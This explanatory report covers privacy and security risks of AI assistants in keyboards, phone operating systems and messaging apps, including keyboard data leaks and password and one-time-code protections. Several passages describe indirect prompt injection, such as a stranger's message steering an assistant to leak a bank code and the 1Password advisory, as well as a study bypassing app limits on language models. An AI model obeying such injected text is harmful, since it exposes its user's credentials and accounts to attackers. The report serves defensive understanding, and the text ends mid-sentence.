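# Security Risks of AI Assistants Built into Keyboards, Operating Systems and Messaging Apps

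## What is an input-layer assistant, and what can it see?

An input-layer assistant is an AI model that can read or write text in many of the applications on a phone or computer. It works in the input layer, the software that carries text between a person and those applications: the keyboard, the operating system's services for text, screen and notifications, and the messaging app. Passwords, bank messages and private conversations have always passed through this layer. More recently, companies have added language models to it, which continue a text by predicting what comes next. These models summarise what a person receives, draft what the person sends and, increasingly, carry out tasks in other applications.

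Working at the input layer matters for security because the assistant reads text its user considers private and may send some of it to a company's servers. It also reads text written by other people, including strangers, and a language model can mistake a sentence in that text for an instruction.

### Keyboard, operating system, messaging app

A keyboard app, which developers call an input method editor (IME), supplies the on-screen keyboard or converts keystrokes to text. Once an Android user selects one, it receives every character the user types in every app, as the security executive Lenny Zeltser explains in *Security of Third-Party Keyboard Apps on Mobile Devices*. It does not receive logins that a password manager fills in, because that text bypasses the keyboard.

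Google's keyboard, Gboard, is a current example. Its Rambler feature, announced in *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*, turns speech into a concise message, leaving out hesitations and self-corrections. Google says it uses the audio only for live transcription and does not store it. Some competing keyboards depend on servers for nearly all their distinctive features. Grammarly Keyboard, which corrects and rewrites text, sends the contents of writing fields to Grammarly's servers once an iPhone user has granted it full access, and CleverType sends text to hosted models such as ChatGPT. Zeltser observes that users who refuse to let such products send their data usually lose the features too.

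The operating system's own assistant can see more. Apple's is Siri AI, which was released as a beta on 14 September 2026, according to iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context* (2026). In its June announcement, Apple (2026) described an assistant that finds things in a person's messages, emails and photos, answers questions about whatever is on the screen, and takes actions across apps. Apple says it can send messages and write almost anywhere the user can type. It also reads text as a person types in order to proofread it automatically, including in most apps from other companies. When it drafts a message, it imitates the tone and punctuation the user normally uses with that recipient, which it could hardly do without drawing on earlier correspondence. Apple did not initially offer Siri AI on iPhones in the EU, or on any device in China.

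Google's counterpart on Android is Gemini. With a grocery list open in a notes app, a user can hold down the power button and ask Gemini to fill a shopping cart with the items. If the user opts in, Gemini can also complete forms with information from connected apps.

An assistant inside a messaging app works within that one app, so it sees less of the phone, but the conversations there may include text from friends, a bank, a delivery firm and strangers. Meta's WhatsApp offers two such features. One summarises the unread messages in a chat, as WhatsApp's *Catch up on conversations with Private Message Summaries* describes. The other, Writing Help, began as a tool for adjusting a message's tone. Since March 2026 it can also draft a reply from the conversation so far, according to WhatsApp's *New Feature Roundup* (2026). Both features were optional and off by default when WhatsApp introduced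 Writing Help in *Get the tone of your message right with Private Writing Help* (2025).

These places are already starting to overlap. In October 2026, the test version of iOS 27.2 put "suggested actions" from Siri AI inside Apple's Messages app (Lovejoy, 2026, *If Apple's AI suggestions in Messages annoys you, there's a solution*), so the operating system's assistant does the job of a chat assistant there.

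### The sandbox, and why an assistant reaches across it

Phone operating systems run each application in a sandbox, a closed compartment with its own storage and memory. A game, for example, cannot open the banking app's files or read the user's chats. If an application is malicious or badly written, the sandbox confines most of the damage to that application's own data. Applications can exchange information only through channels the operating system provides, for instance when the user copies and pastes a sentence, shares a photo, or grants a permission.

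The input layer has never fitted neatly into this arrangement. A keyboard has to work across apps, and the notification service has to display text from all of them. An assistant goes further because much of its value comes from combining information from different apps. In one of Apple's examples, a user receives a text about a potluck dinner, discusses with Siri AI what to bring, and then has it add a recipe to the Notes app. Information from one app influences what the assistant writes into another, without the user copying anything.

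One way an assistant can act inside an app is through particular actions that the app's developer offers it. On Apple's systems, these are called "App Intents". When an app adopts one of Apple's standard types for them, the action becomes a tool that the Siri model can call. Apple's "system orchestrator" software coordinates these tools with a searchable index of the user's content and the information on the screen, according to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*.

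Alternatively, the assistant can operate another app's buttons and fields much as a person would. Gemini can do this on Android with no work from the other app's developer, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). Google launched the feature for selected food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps in the United States and South Korea. According to heise's *Gemini for Android becomes agentic*, the other app runs in a secure virtual window, so Gemini reaches specific apps rather than the whole device, and the user makes the final payment. An assistant can therefore cross the sandbox without removing it, and a lot depends on how much access the designer allows.

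Chung and Badhe (2026), who work at Google, point out in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that a permission may allow an assistant to read the calendar without restricting what it does with the information afterwards. The assistant might combine an event with an email, store a fact it inferred from the two, or later include that fact in a message to someone else. Chung and Badhe treat the operating system's assistant as a layer that selects, stores and routes information, and argue that sandboxing and consent are incomplete protections once data moves through it.

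### One message and its reply

For example, a phone might receive two WhatsApp messages. The first is from the owner's bank and contains a six-digit one-time login code. The second is from a stranger and reads mostly like an ordinary enquiry, but one sentence in it is meant for an AI assistant, not the owner. The owner uses an AI keyboard and has allowed the phone's assistant to read notifications.

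The stranger's message is end-to-end encrypted as it crosses the network, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt it. When it arrives, WhatsApp decrypts it and is briefly the only software on the phone that has the readable text.

That changes when WhatsApp shows the message on the lock screen, because it passes the text, including the bank's code, to the operating system. Since iOS 26, the iPhone has looked for numeric codes of three to eight digits in WhatsApp's notifications and offered them above the keyboard for the user to insert with one tap, according to *Keyboard suggestions*, WhatsApp's guide for businesses that send such codes. iOS does not offer the code while WhatsApp is open on the screen, because it takes the code from the notification and not from the app.

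Other software may also be reading notifications. On iPhones, Apple uses an on-device model to decide which notifications deserve priority. On Android, access depends on the owner's settings. Before Siri AI existed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found that Gemini could not by default read notifications or the text inside secure messaging apps. An owner could, however, grant access through a Google component called Utilities, which reads, summarises and answers notifications, including those from WhatsApp and Signal. EFF found nothing in Google's documentation of Utilities about what notification data it collects, stores or sends to Google.

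Next the owner unlocks the phone and opens WhatsApp. The app displays the text, and an assistant with access to the screen can now read it even if it had no access to the notification. The assistant can also read whatever else is on the screen. A list of chats usually shows the opening words of each recent message, so an owner who asks the assistant about the stranger's enquiry at this point may also show it the bank's code.

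Suppose the owner now asks what is in the new messages. The assistant puts both texts into a single request, so one model receives the code and the stranger's hidden sentence together. Much of the danger depends on this step. The machine that holds the texts varies by product. Apple runs many of its models on the phone and sends heavier requests to Private Cloud Compute, an attested cloud, meaning that its servers prove to the device which software they run before the device sends them data. Apple states that these servers do not keep the data afterwards. If the model runs on ordinary servers, the company that operates them holds a readable copy for as long as its policies allow.

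The owner then types a reply to the stranger, and the keyboard receives every character. If the keyboard does its AI work remotely, its developer's servers receive them too. The operating system's proofreading feature may also process the draft. If the owner had typed the bank's code by hand instead of tapping the system's suggestion, the keyboard would have received that as well.

When the owner presses send, WhatsApp encrypts the reply, so the network again carries only scrambled text. But if the owner had asked Gemini to write and send the reply, Google would have a copy too. At the time of EFF's review, Google by default stored such messages in the owner's Gemini activity history, where human reviewers could read them and Google could use them to train its products. Even with the history switched off, Google kept them for 72 hours.

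### How a model mistakes data for instructions

The stranger's hidden sentence can do harm because a language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. That sequence includes the developer's standing instructions ("summarise the user's messages"), the owner's request and the messages themselves. David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 analysis, that "There is only ever 'next token'."

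David C's title refers to SQL injection, an older and superficially similar problem in which an attacker types a database command into a web page field that expects, say, a name, and the database carries it out. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the field's contents as a command. This works because databases process commands and stored values differently, whereas language models make no such distinction internally. A developer can put markers around a message to show that it is only data, and can train the model to respect them, but the markers are more tokens in the same sequence, so they make an attack harder without ruling it out. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate this flaw in language models the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection, and recommends designing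 systems on the assumption that the model can be fooled.

An indirect prompt injection attack exploits this through text that the assistant reads but its user did not write. One of David C's examples is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV, knowing that the recruiter's software will feed the document to a model. The applicant never accesses the recruiter's system. Similarly, the stranger needs only the owner's phone number, with no password and no malware on the example phone.

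Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a talk from its June developer conference, advises app developers to treat any input from an outside party as a possible point of attack. It gives the calendar as an example, since anyone can send an invitation. By that standard the bank's message is untrusted text too, even if the bank is honest. The talk distinguishes two effects of an injected instruction. It may change the details of an action the user requested, so that a message meant for the user's mother goes to the attacker. Or it may substitute a different action, so that a request to summarise an email ends with the assistant opening a malicious web page.

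A model does not necessarily obey every instruction it comes across. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes training models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones and using automated monitors to block attacks, but acknowledges that the problem remains unsolved.

### Passing on and obeying

An assistant can expose the phone owner's bank code by passing on the text it reads or by obeying instructions in that text. The first can happen without an attacker, because a feature sends the text to a server. The outcome then depends on who can open the stored copy and how well the company protects it. The second happens when someone writes a message to steer the assistant, and the outcome depends on what the assistant is able to do.

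A safeguard against one may do nothing about the other. Running the model on the phone keeps the owner's text off a company's servers, but the model can still follow the stranger's instruction and send the code away in a reply. Chung and Badhe note that local processing determines only where the computation happens. Conversely, an assistant that cannot take any action may still upload everything it reads.

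The dangers combine when a stranger's instruction tells the assistant to disclose something. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks an assistant to handle the night's email, and one message tricks it into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. The developer Simon Willison calls the conditions that allow this the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Apple's engineers use the term in their talk and widen the last condition to cover any action with side effects.

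The example phone meets all three conditions, but not every assistant on it does. A keyboard that only polishes the owner's sentences handles plenty of private text and may well upload it, but it reads little that strangers wrote. WhatsApp's Writing Help does read the stranger's message, but it produces a draft that the owner can review before sending. The system's assistant can read the code, read the stranger's message and send a reply, so its security depends heavily on whether sending requires something besides the model's own judgement, such as the owner's confirmation.

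## What have keyboard apps leaked?

Keyboard apps were sending people's text to company servers years before developers added large language models to them. Their failures since 2016 are a reasonable guide to what can go wrong with today's AI keyboards, although the newer products often send more.

### Why typed text leaves the phone

Chinese is the clearest example of why a keyboard might need a server. The language has tens of thousands of characters, so most people in mainland China type the sound of a word in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, and then choose among the matching characters. Hundreds of characters can match one syllable. A phone can rank the candidates for short inputs, but for longer ones many keyboard apps send the syllables, as the user types, to a more powerful prediction model on a server.

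For most other languages, a phone can make the predictions itself, as the security company Kaspersky points out in *What does your Android keyboard tell strangers?* Keyboards for those languages may still send data to synchronise a personal dictionary between devices, train prediction models or collect statistics, or to provide dictation, translation and rewriting. Wispr Flow, a dictation keyboard, sends recorded speech to its servers, which transcribe it and tidy the transcript with a language model. Large language models usually need more memory and computing power than a phone has, so most apps reach them over the internet.

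These features need different amounts of text. Cloud prediction needs only the phrase the user is typing, though over a day those phrases can add up to most of what a person writes. A rewrite needs the whole draft, including sentences the user may delete before sending. A suggested reply also needs the message it answers, whose author never agreed to the keyboard's terms. *HUOZIIME* (Shan, Xu and Che, 2026) describes an experimental Chinese keyboard that bases its suggestions on the conversation so far, which an authorised chat app passes to it whenever the chat changes. That keyboard does this work on the phone, but one that relied on a server would have to upload both sides of the conversation.

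iPhones block other companies' keyboards from the network by default. To allow access, the developer has to declare that the keyboard needs it, and the user then has to turn on "Allow Full Access" in the settings and accept a warning from iOS. Android grants network access automatically when the user installs the keyboard. When the user later enables it, Android warns that the app "may be able to collect all the text you type", including passwords and credit card numbers.

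Android shows that warning for every keyboard, including those that send nothing. Knockel, Wang and Reichert (2024), in *The not-so-silent type*, argue that the warning therefore does not help users tell a keyboard that uploads text from one that works offline, or a careful uploader from a careless one. They want Android to adopt the iPhone's approach. Even that would settle only whether text leaves the phone. Someone could still intercept the text on the way, the company could fail to protect its copy, or the keyboard could send more than the user expects while working as its developer intended.

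### Interception on the way to the server

The most thorough evidence on interception comes from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. *Please Do Not Make It Public* (2023), its first study of keyboard encryption, examined Sogou, a keyboard from the Chinese company Tencent with more than 455 million monthly users. In May 2023 the researchers obtained the latest Windows, Android and iPhone versions, reverse-engineered them and recorded the traffic they sent.

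Most software protects its connections with TLS, the standard encryption behind HTTPS web addresses. Sogou's developers wrote their own system, EncryptWall, and the keyboard's Windows and Android versions sometimes relied on it alone. The servers' error replies revealed enough about the encrypted contents for an eavesdropper to recover them. Cryptographers had described this type of weakness in 2002, and developers of TLS software had dealt with it by 2003.

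On Windows, the exposed messages contained what the user had recently typed, apparently for an autocompletion service. On Android, pressing a search icon in the keyboard sent everything in the current text field and the name of the app. Another Android message listed every app on the phone, and the researchers could not find a feature that needed it. The iPhone version also had weak home-made encryption, but it sent everything over TLS, so the researchers knew of no way to exploit the weakness.

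Citizen Lab reported the flaws in Sogou to Tencent on 31 May 2023. On 25 June Tencent dismissed the report through its security portal, then eighteen hours later apologised and asked the researchers not to make it public. In a letter that Citizen Lab (2023) published, Sogou's developers promised to move all Windows and Android transmissions to HTTPS. The Android release meant to fix this still sent some data the old way, but by 20 July the developers had fixed every reported flaw.

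The researchers then looked at keyboards from nine companies: Tencent (this time for QQ Pinyin), two other keyboard developers, and six phone makers that install keyboards on their devices. Between August and November 2023, they collected the latest versions, using phones made for the mainland Chinese market, and turned on the cloud features. In most cases they assumed an attacker who only watches network traffic. According to Citizen Lab's *Chinese Keyboard App Vulnerabilities Explained*, that could be an internet provider, a VPN operator or someone on the same Wi-Fi network.

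Eight of the nine companies, all but Huawei, had at least one keyboard that exposed everything the user typed. The table shows what Knockel and colleagues found and the status as of 1 April 2024, after they had contacted the companies.

| Company | Problem in 2023 | Position on 1 April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent (QQ Pinyin) | Same flaw as Sogou | Still open |
| Baidu | Windows: same built-in key in every copy; Android and iPhone: weak home-made encryption | Worst flaw fixed, weaknesses left |
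| iFlytek | Android: predictable key | Fixed |
| Samsung | Own keyboard: no encryption for pinyin on Chinese models; Baidu version: readable | Own keyboard fixed; Baidu version still weak |
| Huawei | None found | No change needed |
| Xiaomi | Sogou, Baidu and iFlytek versions readable | Sogou and iFlytek fixed; Baidu still weak |
| OPPO | Sogou and Baidu versions readable | Sogou fixed; Baidu still weak |
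| Vivo | Sogou version readable | Fixed |
| Honor | Default Baidu keyboard readable | Still open |

The usual mistake was to rely only on symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt a message. If every copy of an app contains that key, or can work it out from something predictable, anyone who studies the app can get the key too. TLS avoids this problem because the phone and the server agree on a new key for each connection without revealing it to anyone watching the traffic.

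Knockel and colleagues conclude that many developers made the same kind of error independently, since no shared piece of software explains the flaws. They think deliberate backdoors for the Chinese government are unlikely, because the text was already going to servers under Chinese jurisdiction and the flaws exposed it to every other government too. The keyboards' age is a better but partial explanation. All the vulnerable ones first appeared before 2013, when TLS was less widespread and had well-known problems of its own. That does not explain why the developers kept their own encryption for another decade, especially since Sogou and iFlytek switched to TLS quickly once someone complained.

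Based on market share, Citizen Lab estimated that the flaws in the two studies affected up to one billion people. Sogou, Baidu and iFlytek together had more than 95% of the Chinese market for separately installed keyboards, and the three phone makers whose default keyboards were vulnerable had nearly half of China's smartphone market in 2023. The figure is an upper estimate of how many people used these keyboards, and Kaspersky notes that only those typing pinyin with cloud prediction switched on were exposed.

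Nobody has shown that text was intercepted this way on a large scale. Knockel and colleagues consider it possible, because leaked documents show that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, exploited similarly weak encryption in a Chinese web browser. An eavesdropper could have intercepted text from most of the keyboards without sending anything, so the companies would have had nothing to notice. Anyone who recorded the traffic could also decrypt it later, even if the keyboard had since been updated.

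Vendors responded unevenly, and some fixes were hard for users to get. iFlytek did not respond to an email in English, but replied within three days once the researchers added a Chinese subject line and summary, and promptly fixed its app. Baidu fixed the most serious problem but never replied. Honor referred the researchers to Baidu, and their Honor phone could not update its default keyboard through the app store. QQ Pinyin had not been updated since 2020 but was still available to download. Samsung's store required users to have an account to get the update.

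The problem may also extend beyond the keyboards in the table. Knockel and colleagues found more than forty other Android apps containing the address of a Sogou or Baidu keyboard server, but did not test them. Tencent asked the researchers to wait three more months before naming the apps connected with Sogou, and they took this request as a hint that many of those apps were vulnerable.

### Exposure on the server

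In December 2017, researchers at the Kromtech Security Center found that the database of ai.type, a customisable keyboard whose developer claimed more than 40 million users, had no password, so anyone who came across the server could read it. TLS would not have prevented this leak. The database held 577 gigabytes of data on more than 31 million people, apparently all Android users, according to *Popular virtual keyboard app leaks 31 million users' personal data*, a ZDNet report republished by CBS News. The breach catalogue Have I Been Pwned, in *ai.type Data Breach*, counts over 20 million distinct email addresses.

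Much of the data that ai.type exposed had little to do with typing. Records contained names, precise locations and device identifiers, and some tables listed the apps on a person's phone, including banking and dating apps. The keyboard had also copied users' address books. One table held 374.6 million phone numbers and another 10.7 million email addresses, so the leak presumably included many people who had never installed the app.

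Another table in the ai.type database contained more than 8.6 million entries of text that people had typed with the keyboard. ZDNet checked a portion of the database and found phone numbers, web searches and, in some cases, email addresses next to their passwords. The company's website had promised that typed text "stays encrypted and private" and that the keyboard never learned from password fields, but the database was not encrypted. Co-founder Eitan Fitusi, who owned the database, secured the server only after several attempts to contact him. ZDNet did not report whether criminals had copied the data by then.

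SwiftKey, Microsoft's keyboard, leaked user data the year before without any intrusion. It learned each user's vocabulary and kept a copy in the cloud for those who chose to synchronise it. In July 2016, users began to see strangers' email addresses and phone numbers among their word suggestions, according to The Register's *No need to panic, says SwiftKey, as email addresses, phone numbers appear* (2016). One person who had installed only English received German predictions from someone else's typing.

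SwiftKey switched off synchronisation and removed email addresses from its predictions. It blamed a bug in the synchronisation service and said that the vast majority of users were unaffected, but gave no number. It also said the bug "did not pose a security issue". Android Authority's *SwiftKey suspends cloud syncing after data leak* (2016) reasonably disputed this, since strangers were seeing other people's contact details. The leak was much smaller than ai.type's, as far as outsiders could tell, but it shows that a personalised prediction model stores private text. A mix-up between accounts was enough to make the keyboard suggest one person's details to another.

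### What keyboards send by design

After its encryption was fixed, Sogou's keyboard still sent what users typed to servers in mainland China as part of its normal operation. Citizen Lab warned people at high risk that the company, and anyone it shared the data with, could still read it.

Google's and Microsoft's keyboards generally send less. Knockel and colleagues did not test Gboard or Apple's keyboard because neither had a feature for sending keystrokes to a cloud prediction service. In 2021 Doug Leith of Trinity College Dublin and two colleagues at the University of Edinburgh recorded the traffic of six variants of Android, including the data sent by Gboard and SwiftKey. On the Huawei phone, SwiftKey sent Microsoft details of app use over time, which revealed when the owner was writing a text message, using the search bar or looking for a contact, according to Trinity College Dublin's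 *Study reveals scale of data-sharing from Android mobile phones* (2021).

Kamil Swierkosz's 2022 dissertation at Trinity, *How Private Are Android Keyboards?*, examined the keyboards themselves. According to both Kaspersky and PlugOS's *What Does Your Keyboard Know About You* (2026), Gboard and SwiftKey sent the language and length of every word typed, along with the exact time and the app in use. SwiftKey also recorded whether the user had typed the word in full, swiped it or accepted a prediction. Both keyboards attached the user's advertising ID to this data, a code that lets companies recognise the same person across apps.

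These records do not contain the words themselves, and both keyboards sent them over standard TLS. But Kaspersky argues that a company holding the times and lengths of words from many users could work out who was writing to whom in any messaging app. It does not suggest that either company does this. Users can limit some of this collection, since switching off "Share Usage Statistics" in Gboard stopped it from reporting word lengths and app names. A third keyboard in the study, AnySoftKeyboard, sent no usage data at all.

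Microsoft says that, by default, nothing SwiftKey learns about a person's typing leaves the device. Users who sign in can have fragments of data about the words they use backed up to the cloud. On a separate help page, Microsoft says the keyboard periodically sends usage statistics, such as the total number of characters, and calls them anonymous. The claim about learned vocabulary is compatible with the Trinity measurements, because those concern data about words and not the words themselves. The claim of anonymity is harder to reconcile with the use of an advertising ID, unless Microsoft has changed that practice since 2022.

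Google has tried to learn from people's typing without collecting it, using a technique called federated learning. Each phone trains a copy of the prediction model on what its owner types and sends back only the resulting changes to the model, which the server combines with those from other phones. But the changes depend on the text and can be used to reconstruct it. In *Two Models are Better than One* (2022), Suliman and Leith attacked the method behind Gboard's next-word prediction. They recovered typed words with high accuracy and could largely put them back in order to reconstruct the sentences. Training on small batches of text and adding random noise on the phone did not prevent this.

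The following year, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reported that Google had strengthened Gboard's protections by adding secure aggregation, which combines many phones' changes so that the server does not see any one phone's contribution, and differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much the finished model can reveal about one person. Both should make reconstruction considerably harder, though this is Google's account of its own system. The protections apply to training, so they do not cover a feature that sends a user's sentence to a server to produce an answer.

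### Keyboards with language models

Most AI writing features need network access. Shan and colleagues compared six keyboards that include large language models and classed five as relying mainly on the cloud: SwiftKey, Baidu, Sogou, the WeChat keyboard and Doubao. The sixth, iFlytek's, divided the work between phone and server. They made the comparison to introduce a competing design and did not test the products' traffic, but their findings agree with what the makers of Grammarly and CleverType say about their own products.

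In its 2024 findings, Citizen Lab suggested Gboard and Apple's keyboard as alternatives that did not depend on the cloud. That advice is now more complicated because Google has added cloud AI features to Gboard, as Zeltser notes in *Security of Third-Party Keyboard Apps on Mobile Devices*, though on some Pixel phones Gboard's suggested replies come from Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the device. Apple's keyboard can also use Private Cloud Compute for larger tasks. Whether a keyboard keeps text on the phone now depends on which feature the user chooses.

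Wispr Flow, which makes a cloud keyboard, says that with Privacy Mode on, it discards audio as soon as it has transcribed it. CleverType, another cloud keyboard, excludes password fields from processing, according to its privacy policy. Neither statement is evidence of what happens on the server, and ai.type made a similar promise about passwords.

Citizen Lab showed that Sogou's encryption was faulty by taking apart software on its own devices, but it could not see inside the keyboard companies' servers. Researchers could use the same methods to check whether an AI keyboard encrypts a draft properly and whether it sends more than the draft, but not whether the company deletes the draft, keeps it for training or lets employees read it. Checking that would take an auditor with access to the servers, or an attested cloud. The Citizen Lab and Trinity measurements do not answer these questions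 for rewriting and dictation because they dealt with cloud prediction, usage statistics and model training.

*LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025) looked more broadly at Android apps that use language models. The researchers tried to get round the limits developers had set in 181 such apps, for example on the number of questions a user may ask or the topics the model will discuss, and succeeded in 127 (70%). Three-quarters of the attacks could cost the developer money directly, because developers usually pay the model's provider for each use. The researchers then built a tool to find and exploit such weaknesses automatically, which worked on 120 of 2,950 apps. This lower share is hard to compare with the first because the tool worked without a person's help.

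Some of the weaknesses came from apps that contacted the model's provider directly, since anyone who takes such an app apart may find its credentials. Ibrahim and colleagues also blame the lack of a standard, secure way to connect mobile apps to models, which leaves developers to devise their own. The Chinese keyboard developers had similar problems with encryption, although a standard solution was available to them.

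LM-Scout covers attackers who control their own phones and want free or unrestricted use of an app's AI model, which would not in itself give them another person's drafts. The study is therefore indirect evidence for someone choosing an AI keyboard. It suggests that many developers add AI features without securing the connection well, but it did not measure how often that exposes what people type.

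Running the model on the phone would avoid sending text to a server. Shan and colleagues showed that this is feasible for short completions by compressing a small model to 485 megabytes. On a phone with 12 gigabytes of memory, it produced 24 to 25 tokens per second, fast enough to keep up with typing. But a personalised keyboard has to store facts about its user, and theirs keeps them on the phone as readable text. It declined to store irrelevant or meaningless input in only 87 of 122 test cases (about 71%). Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the stored facts would be vulnerable if someone compromised the phone.

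## How are passwords and one-time codes protected?

Phones protect passwords and one-time codes more carefully than other text. The operating system applies some protections automatically. Others take effect only if an app's developer marks a text field or window as sensitive, so the same password can be well hidden in one app and readable in another.

### Typing a password

On an iPhone, app developers can mark a text field for secure entry, which shows typed characters as dots. When the user taps such a field, iOS replaces any other company's keyboard with Apple's own, then restores the other keyboard when the user moves to an ordinary field, according to Apple's developer guide *Custom Keyboard*. The keyboard's maker cannot prevent the swap. App developers can also block other companies' keyboards throughout their app, and Apple suggests that a bank might do so.

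iOS enforces the swap, but the developer has to ask for it by marking the field. Secure entry is off by default, according to Apple's *isSecureTextEntry*. Turning it on also stops the user from copying the field's contents and, in some cases, keeps them out of screen recordings. A developer who forgot to turn it on for a password would probably notice, since the password would appear in plain text.

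Android keeps the user's chosen keyboard in place for password fields. The app tells the keyboard that the field is for a password, and Google's guide for keyboard developers describes the keyboard showing symbols in place of the text. The keyboard still receives every character, so Android's safeguards concern which keyboard is in use. According to Google's *InputMethodManager* documentation, the user has to enable each new keyboard in the settings, and an ordinary app cannot switch keyboards on the user's behalf.

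An Android developer can also ask the keyboard not to learn from what the user types in a field. Google's *EditorInfo* warns that this is "not a guarantee", because some keyboards may ignore it. Android 16 added a similar setting for AI writing tools, which let a keyboard replace the user's text with generated text. The tools are on by default in every text field, but the app can switch them off for passwords.

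iOS therefore enforces CleverType's promise to exclude password fields wherever an app has marked them as such, whereas Android users have to trust the company to keep it. They can avoid relying on that promise by letting a password manager fill in the login.

### Hiding a secret on the screen

An assistant that never receives what a person types may still read a password or code from the screen. Android developers can prevent this with FLAG_SECURE, a setting that applies to a whole window. Android then keeps the window out of screenshots and out of what it passes to the user's assistant, and does not show it on external displays such as televisions. Google's *Secure sensitive activities* lists banking apps and password managers as examples of where the setting is useful. Google cautions that the setting sometimes fails to detect a screen recording and does not reliably stop overlay attacks,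 in which a malicious app draws its own window over another.

FLAG_SECURE has become more important with Android 17. On some devices, a system feature called Content Capture, which is on by default, lets on-device AI analyse what is on the screen. Developers used to be able to turn it off for their own apps, but in apps built for Android 17 they have to use FLAG_SECURE instead, according to Google's *Behavior changes*. Developers who want to keep a screen from the phone's AI must therefore also stop users from taking screenshots of it. Some will probably decide that this inconveniences users too much.

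Software can also read the screen through an accessibility service, an interface made for disabled users that lets an app read the screen and press its controls. Criminals have used it to steal passwords and financial details. Android 16 lets developers mark part of a screen as sensitive (Manuel and Clifford, 2025, *Enhancing Android security*). Android then hides that part from every app that uses the interface without declaring itself an accessibility tool. Google Play rejects apps that make this declaration falsely. An AI assistant that uses the interface only for convenience should therefore be unable to read a password if the developer of the app displaying it has marked it as sensitive.

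During screen sharing, Android 15 and later versions also hide the contents of private notifications from remote viewers, and hide the screen from them while the user enters a username, password or card number, according to Google's *I/O 2024* (2024).

### One-time codes

A one-time code arrives on the phone as a message, so any software that can read messages or notifications may be able to read it. *Access Notifications* (2019), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack methods, lists malware that monitors notifications.

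Android 15 began hiding one-time codes from most apps with notification access, the permission that lets an app read other apps' notifications. Android Authority reported that a system component looks for codes in each notification and removes them before passing the text on. Neither the bank nor the user has to do anything, but the component may miss a code in an unusual format.

Google exempted a few types of app, such as those that connect a smartwatch, but other useful software lost access. Microsoft's Phone Link, which shows a phone's notifications on a Windows PC, began warning users that some would no longer appear, although certain Samsung phones were an exception, according to Android Authority's *Android 15 is preventing Windows Phone Link from showing certain notifications* (2024). In higher-risk situations, Android 16 also hides codes on the lock screen until the owner unlocks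 the phone, according to Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* (2025).

An app may also have permission to read text messages directly rather than through notifications. Android delays some messages containing codes by three hours for such apps, by which time most codes have expired. Before Android 17, the delay mainly covered texts in a special format that identifies the app a code is meant for. According to Google's *Behavior changes*, Android 17 extends the delay for all apps to texts that name the website the code is for. It also delays ordinary texts containing codes, but only for apps built for Android 17, so an older app with permission to read messages can still see them immediately.

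Google exempts the default messaging app from the delay because it needs to show codes immediately. Google also lists "the default SMS assistant app" as an example of an exempt app, but it is unclear whether this includes a general assistant such as Gemini.

iPhones offer codes from text messages above the keyboard, as they do with WhatsApp's, for up to three minutes, according to Apple. The message itself remains in the conversation for any assistant that can read it.

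### Secrets in ordinary text

These protections cover the fields where developers expect secrets. Other secrets, such as answers to security questions and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets, are just as valuable to a thief but often go into ordinary fields. Many developers mark card number fields as secure, but iOS does not require it, according to Auri's *AI Keyboard Privacy on iOS*. Auri sells an AI keyboard, but its account fits Apple's documentation on this point.

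A keyboard can also read text that the user did not type with it. On an iPhone, it can read the selected text and some of the text around the cursor, which it needs for autocorrection, according to Apple's *Creating a custom keyboard*. Android recommends that apps give the keyboard the complete text of a field when typing begins. So if someone adds a line to a note that contains passwords, the keyboard may receive those passwords.

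Secure entry also prevents copying out of a protected field, but it doesn't protect a password that the user copies from a chat or a note. If the user then pastes it into an ordinary field, perhaps to send it to a relative, the keyboard can read it. A password sent in a chat also appears on both people's screens, where each person's assistant may be able to read it.

A filter could remove secrets from the screen's text before an assistant receives it. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) tested one on 480 computer-generated images of screens that software developers might share while asking for help, such as command windows and error logs. The images contained 968 credentials and personal details that text-recognition software could read. The filter removed 889 of them (about 92%), compared with 58% for Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal data.

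The filter is deterministic, following fixed rules rather than a model's judgement, but 79 items still got through. On kinds of screen that Negi and Beshane had held back when designing the rules, it caught 97% of the secrets but kept only 76% of the text relevant to the task. They were testing their own design on artificial screens, and the results may not carry over to a phone, where a password in a chat can look like any other word. Some such filter is clearly needed, since early versions of Microsoft's Recall, which takes frequent screenshots of a PC, stored sensitive content unfiltered.

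### Using a password without seeing it

A password manager can fill in a login without showing the password to an assistant, but the assistant may still be able to use the account. An unlocked manager generally treats whoever is operating the browser as its owner, and that may now be an assistant.

The widely used password manager 1Password published a warning about AI assistants that operate the browser in January 2026, after Stav Cohen and the research team at the security company Zenity reported the problem. *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026) describes the risk when such an assistant reads untrusted text, such as an email or calendar invitation, while the 1Password extension is unlocked. A malicious instruction in that text could lead the assistant to have the extension fill in a login. It could also lead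 the assistant to open 1Password's website, where the unlocked extension may sign it in automatically. The assistant can then do what the owner could, including viewing saved items and their passwords and changing settings.

Several of 1Password's limits still apply. The extension fills a password only on a site that matches the saved address, so a fake bank page would not receive it. It handles one item at a time and cannot export the whole collection. It asks for confirmation before filling in credit cards or contact details, and a web page cannot hide that request. Nobody can use the extension while it is locked.

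Hall and Sen stress that the attack does not break 1Password's encryption or bypass its controls, because the extension performs only actions that a signed-in user could perform. That is accurate, but it also explains the danger. The address check protects against a fake site, and does nothing about unwanted actions on the real one. The company responded by adding a way to turn off automatic sign-in to its website. The advisory recommends these changes:

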